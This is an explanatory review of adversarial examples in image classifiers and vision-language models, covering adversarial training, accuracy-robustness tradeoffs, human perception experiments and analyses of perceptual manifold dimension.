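Because adversarial training discourages the use of brittle features, comparing networks with and without it is one way to find out what those features were doing. They evidently helped with accuracy on unaltered images, but Yin and colleagues found that the effect on damaged images was mixed:

| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
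|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% |
| Blurred as if through rough glass | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Average over 15 kinds of damage | 77.3% | 81.0% |

Noise and blur mainly affect fine detail, which the robust network has learned to ignore. Fog changes the broad areas of light and dark, which the network now depends on more heavily. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern. Severe blurring cut a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 18.6%, while an adversarially trained one did significantly better.

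Adversarial training also changes the input gradient, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss. For an ordinary network, a picture of the gradient looks like static. Tsipras and colleagues found that after adversarial training it follows the edges and other visible parts of the object. When they used PGD to make large changes to an image, the robust network's adversarial examples began to look like members of the wrong class. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the gradients of robust networks favour low frequencies. The shift is smaller on ImageNet, where Maiya and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks already favour low to middle frequencies and that adversarial training only concentrates them further.

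As a network becomes more robust, its internal description of an image, the list of numbers just before its class scores, also matches what people see more closely. Springer's team changed one photograph until its description matched that of another. With a weakly robust network, the result still looked like the first photograph, but with more robust networks it looked increasingly like the second. Salvatore and colleagues link robustness to smaller perceptual manifolds, the sets of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class.

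Adversarial training does not necessarily teach a network to see shapes. On the mixed images, adversarially trained networks look much more shape-based than ordinary ones. But when Kim and colleagues tested 12 of them on images with only a shape or only a texture, they found no significant shift in preference, and the networks had not become better at using either. A network that loses some of its texture features will choose shape more often when the two conflict, even if it is no better at recognizing shapes.

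### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If brittle features help with accuracy, giving them up should lower it. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, averaging the 10,000 weak features gives 99.9% accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 reduces that to almost zero. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, and no classifier can do better under attack.

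The input gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so the same problem also shows how adversarial training changes gradients. Adversarial training takes weight that was spread over thousands of weak features and concentrates it on the strong one.

But the conflict depends on how far the attacker can shift each weak feature. If the limit is 0.01, the signal in the average falls from 0.03 to 0.02, which is still twice the noise, and the average gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. The weak features are then more accurate than the strong one with or without the attack, so there is no reason to give them up. If the limit is 0.02, the average is right 84% of the time under attack, so the strong feature is the safer choice again.

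Wang and colleagues prove that a network can't be both accurate and robust on a photograph if removing the high frequencies changes the label it gives and the allowed change to the image is large enough to remove them. This is true almost by definition, since the filtered image is then an adversarial example. The proof only covers networks that already use high frequencies in this way, and doesn't rule out another network that is accurate without them.

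The conflict between accuracy and robustness on photographs probably isn't fundamental. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes are wide enough for a classifier to be perfectly accurate and also robust to perturbations of the usual size. When Tsipras and colleagues used only a few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised accuracy on new ones, especially on MNIST, probably because the perturbed copies acted as extra data.

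### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also fail by changing its answer too little. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built networks that can run in reverse, from output to image. The output of such a network consists of the class scores and a second set of numbers that holds all the other information about the image. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the second set of numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first photograph.

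The network's answer depended on so little of the picture that nearly everything a person would look at could change without affecting it. Ordinary networks therefore ignore changes that are obvious to people, in addition to reacting to changes people can't see.

Adversarial training deals with only one of these faults and can make the other worse. It trains the network to give the same label to every altered image within the budget. If some of those images really belong to another class, the network learns to mislabel them. This is a practical problem on MNIST, where researchers often used L∞ budgets of 0.3 or 0.4. A change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, which leaves little of the original digit. A change of 0.5 can turn any digit into a plain grey square.

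Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found small changes to MNIST digits that altered the digit for a person but not for the network. They succeeded even against networks with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget could alter the network's label. The guarantee held, so the network gave its old answer even though people now read a different digit. Such an image is an adversarial example under the error-region definition but not under the prediction-change one, so the usual robustness tests miss it.

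The separation between classes in the dataset ensures that no real 3 lies within the budget of a real 8, but someone can still draw a digit in between that most people would read as a 3. A budget of 8/255 on colour photographs leaves much less room for this.

### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench lists a 2019 network with a robust accuracy of 59.53% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best network on the list now reaches 73.71%. The best network also labels about 94% of unaltered images correctly, roughly the same as the ordinary network on the list. Its designers used a very large network and many computer-generated training images, so they partly replaced the loss of accuracy with a need for more computation. On ImageNet, at half that budget (4/255), the best networks on RobustBench in 2025 had a robust accuracy of about 60%. More than a decade after the first experiments, changes too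 small to notice still defeat the best classifiers on at least a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and about two fifths of ImageNet images.

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words, have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to alter the images given to two models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both models answered questions about the altered images less accurately. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell less under attack, particularly when the changes were larger.

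Later results for vision-language models are consistent with the findings about frequency in classifiers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 were highly effective whether they used only low frequencies, only high frequencies or the whole range. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that perturbations harmed two InternVL3 models most at the frequencies the models detected best. Filtering out those frequencies did less harm than perturbing them, which suggests that the models could do without the information there but still used it when it was misleading.

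## Comparing classifiers with human perception

Robust accuracy measures how often a classifier gives an altered image the label that people gave the original. This is a fair test only if people would give the altered image the same label. Early researchers mostly judged this for themselves by looking at the images. Later experiments measured how people respond, and the results depend on how long people look, what question they answer and which network the changes target.

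### A bias in forced choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered ImageNet photographs from three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage) until ten networks all gave the other label in the pair. They changed pixel values by up to 32 steps on a 255-step scale, which is four times the usual limit and visible on a screen. They then tested 38 people, who saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that interrupted further processing, and then pressed one of two buttons to choose a label.

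Any added pattern might make a picture harder to recognize, so in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) also added the same patterns upside down. The upside-down patterns changed the labels that two other networks gave for at most 1.5% of images. People's error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the pattern was the right way up, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

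In another test by Elsayed and colleagues, both answers offered to participants were wrong. They might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the class the image had been altered towards more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the alterations did more than make the images unclear.

People with no time limit generally still recognized the original object. In a later untimed version of the cat and dog task, participants got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% when the pattern was upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that part of the original effect may come from patterns covering useful parts of the picture.

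The main experiments used smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For a photograph of an omelette, one version might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants were asked which looked more like a cat. About 390 people took part in this experiment, with changes of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. On average, they chose the version altered towards the object named in the question about 6 percentage points more often than chance.

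With changes of only 2 steps, people chose this version 52% of the time, and a network that had played no part in making the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. If a person or network follows the change on a share q of the trials and guesses on the rest, the expected score is q + (1 − q)/2. Under this assumption, 52% corresponds to following the change on 4% of trials, and 85.3% to following it on 71%.

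The forced-choice task is very sensitive because both versions show the same omelette, so people have little else to base their choice on. When participants labelled single altered pictures, they made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps. The changes therefore slightly bias a forced choice without altering what people see.

Veerabadran and colleagues also designed the changes to fool several networks at once and to survive rotation, resizing and shifting. Changes made for a single network might have less effect on people. In a direct comparison, changes made with vision transformers affected people more than changes made with convolutional networks, and followed the edges in the picture more closely. This fits the earlier evidence from Springer and colleagues that some brittle features are small parts of patterns that people use.

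### Guessing a network's answer

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported much stronger agreement between people and networks, but mostly with a different kind of image. Many were "fooling images", abstract patterns or static that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. In most of the eight experiments, participants had unlimited time to guess which label a machine had given. When they chose between the network's label and a random alternative for 48 patterns, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

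Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% figure is a percentage of participants, not of answers. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average. The calculation counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one, so about 45% of participants would count as agreeing if they all guessed at random. Average agreement per image was only 10.1%, compared with 2.1% expected by chance, and much of it came from a few patterns that resemble the labeled object, such as a chain-link fence.

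Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong answers more plausible. For one pattern, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such patterns, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time on average, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. Chance would give 25%. The researchers also made new images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until a network gave a confident label. People did no better than chance when asked which of three such images contained a named object.

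Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could identify the classifier's wrong label after a tiny change spread over a whole photograph. They also pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. A standard classifier can't distinguish between looking like a dog and being one, because it has to choose a label from its list. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an experiment that gives people a "Cannot tell" button, because a forced choice mixes recognition with lucky guesses.

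### Small changes that people do see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that image changes with a small L2 size could strongly alter the category people saw when the changes were made with adversarially trained networks. Changes made with ordinary networks fooled those networks but left people largely unaffected.

This creates a problem for measuring robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, a model that accepts images, then labelled the 2,629 test images the network misclassified under attack. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one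 person did so with high confidence.

By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a different animal. An image whose true label has changed isn't strictly an adversarial example. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The network still fails on 1,902 valid images, so most of its failures remain.

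Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they would correctly label every image the network got right. They also extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation went into training. The agreement between these figures is suggestive, but the human estimate relies on three labellers from the research team. The network also got about 630 of the 2,629 images it misclassified under attack wrong without any attack, so some of the images were already difficult.

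Robust networks may share some weaknesses with people and still classify images differently from them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Ten people then chose between the two labels. Across the four networks in the study, a network's label matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

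The scores are near 50% partly because of the experiment's design. For each picture, two networks give different answers and only two answers are available, so exactly one of the networks agrees with each person, and the four networks must average about 50%. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which Reznik and colleagues didn't use to make the pictures, provide a better comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

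### Everything a network would call a cat

These experiments start from a limited set of pictures. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied all the possible images that a network would confidently put in a class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold and define it as

PM = { images x with all values between 0 and 1, for which p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives class c. To sample from the set, they start with random static and follow the gradient, much as PGD does, until this probability passes 0.9.

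They then estimate the number of dimensions in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along D perpendicular directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

This equals D if all the variances are the same and 1 if only one direction varies. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

The other method, two nearest neighbours, divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In a d-dimensional set, the share of samples for which this ratio is at most μ is 1 − μ^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. The method underestimates d unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so the results for networks are lower bounds.

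| Set of images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | About 10 | About 20 |
| Perceptual manifold, ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Perceptual manifold, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | About 250 | At least 150 |
| Photographs of one type of scene | 150,528 | About 20 | About 45 |
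| Perceptual manifold, CLIP | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | At least 3,450 |

CLIP compares an image with a written description, so the manifold for a description contains the images whose similarity to it is at least 0.6. Salvatore and colleagues used descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and, as a control, the string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The manifold for the meaningless string had about the same number of dimensions as those for real descriptions, and samples from all of them looked like static. The high dimension therefore isn't specific to how CLIP represents bedrooms, and may reflect how CLIP responds to images in general or how the researchers sampled them.

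They argue that these differences in dimension explain adversarial examples. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network should accept exponentially more images as cats than people would. If the "cat" manifold fills most of the input space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

### Eighteen networks and a simple model

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie further from other images. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The squared L2 distance from random static to the manifold was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Distances from photographs to the "truck" manifold were slightly smaller but followed the same pattern across networks.

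For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples looked like a horse, a dog and a deer, and those classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, no sample was recognizable, and the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

A simple model shows how dimension could affect distance. Suppose the manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point in a D-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

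(D − d)/6 + [ √(d/6) − R ]²

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii, and the second term is zero if R is larger than √(d/6). The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each of these directions adds 1/6.

For D = 3,072, the first term is 509 when d = 20 and only 2 when d = 3,060. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues found that the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. (The formula gives about 11 for the full-dimensional case, because it treats an uneven ellipsoid as a sphere.)

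A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. The usual budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.7, and standard attacks on ordinary networks succeed with smaller changes. Higher dimension can therefore bring a set closer in the model, but not close enough to account for real adversarial examples.

### Dimension, volume and distance

The argument is weakest where it infers volume from dimension. Shrinking every sample towards the centre by a factor of 100 leaves the participation ratio unchanged but divides the volume by 100^d, where d is the number of dimensions. In the simple model, a full-dimensional ellipsoid with R = 1 has a first term of zero and a second term of (22.6 − 1)², or about 468, so it is almost as far from a random point as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

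These manifolds can't all fill most of the input space, because an image can't have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once. The ten CIFAR-10 manifolds therefore don't overlap, and on average each takes up at most a tenth of the space. For CLIP, random static typically has a similarity of only about 0.25 to simple descriptions, far below the threshold of 0.6, so CLIP's manifold must take up a tiny share of the volume despite a participation ratio above 135,000. Theorems on concentration of measure show that a set can be close to almost every point without being large.

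In the strict mathematical sense, each CIFAR-10 manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction leaves an image inside the manifold. The same is presumably true of the set of images that people would accept as cats, since a cat photograph with very faint static added is still a photograph of a cat. The estimates of 250 and 3,060 describe how evenly the samples spread out. The figures of 10 to 20 describe the photographs in a dataset, and nobody has measured the full set of images that people would accept as members of a class.

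The sampling method also links the measured dimension to the distance between the starting static and the manifold. Random static varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072 before the search begins. If a network is easy to fool, the search changes the static very little, and the samples keep nearly all of that variation. A robust network requires larger changes, which can push different samples towards shared patterns and lower the ratio. The high dimension may therefore be a result of the short distance to the manifold rather than its cause.

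The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to the test images they label correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A robust network's manifold therefore leaves out many ordinary photographs of the class, and the stricter requirement may itself make the samples less varied.

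Adversarial training could also produce the correlation across the 18 networks by changing both robustness and the shape of the manifold. A stronger test would train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds without showing them adversarial examples, and measure their robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained this way. In the most robust networks, the main directions in which samples varied overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than chance would predict, so these networks had not simply come to match natural images.

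### Labels far from any photograph

The samples show that a network confidently labels images far removed from photographs, even if the link from dimension to fragility is uncertain. Starting from random static, the search usually finds an image that an ordinary network labels a cat with more than 90% confidence, and it can do the same for the other classes. Dujmović and colleagues' results with similar static suggest that people can't find the object in such images even when they know what to look for.

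A typical deep network can generalise non-locally, labelling an unfamiliar truck correctly even if no training image is nearby. But it can also confidently classify static that is just as far from the training images. Ordinary training rewards the network for separating trucks from the other nine classes in photographs, and never penalises it for calling static a truck. Its accuracy on distant photographs therefore shows that it can tell the classes apart there, but does not show that it has learned which images contain a truck at all.

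A classifier can confidently label a large set of images without using complex features, though. A linear classifier on raw pixels confidently labels every image far enough to one side of a flat boundary "cat", even if the image is static. The set of these images also has as many dimensions as the space of all images.
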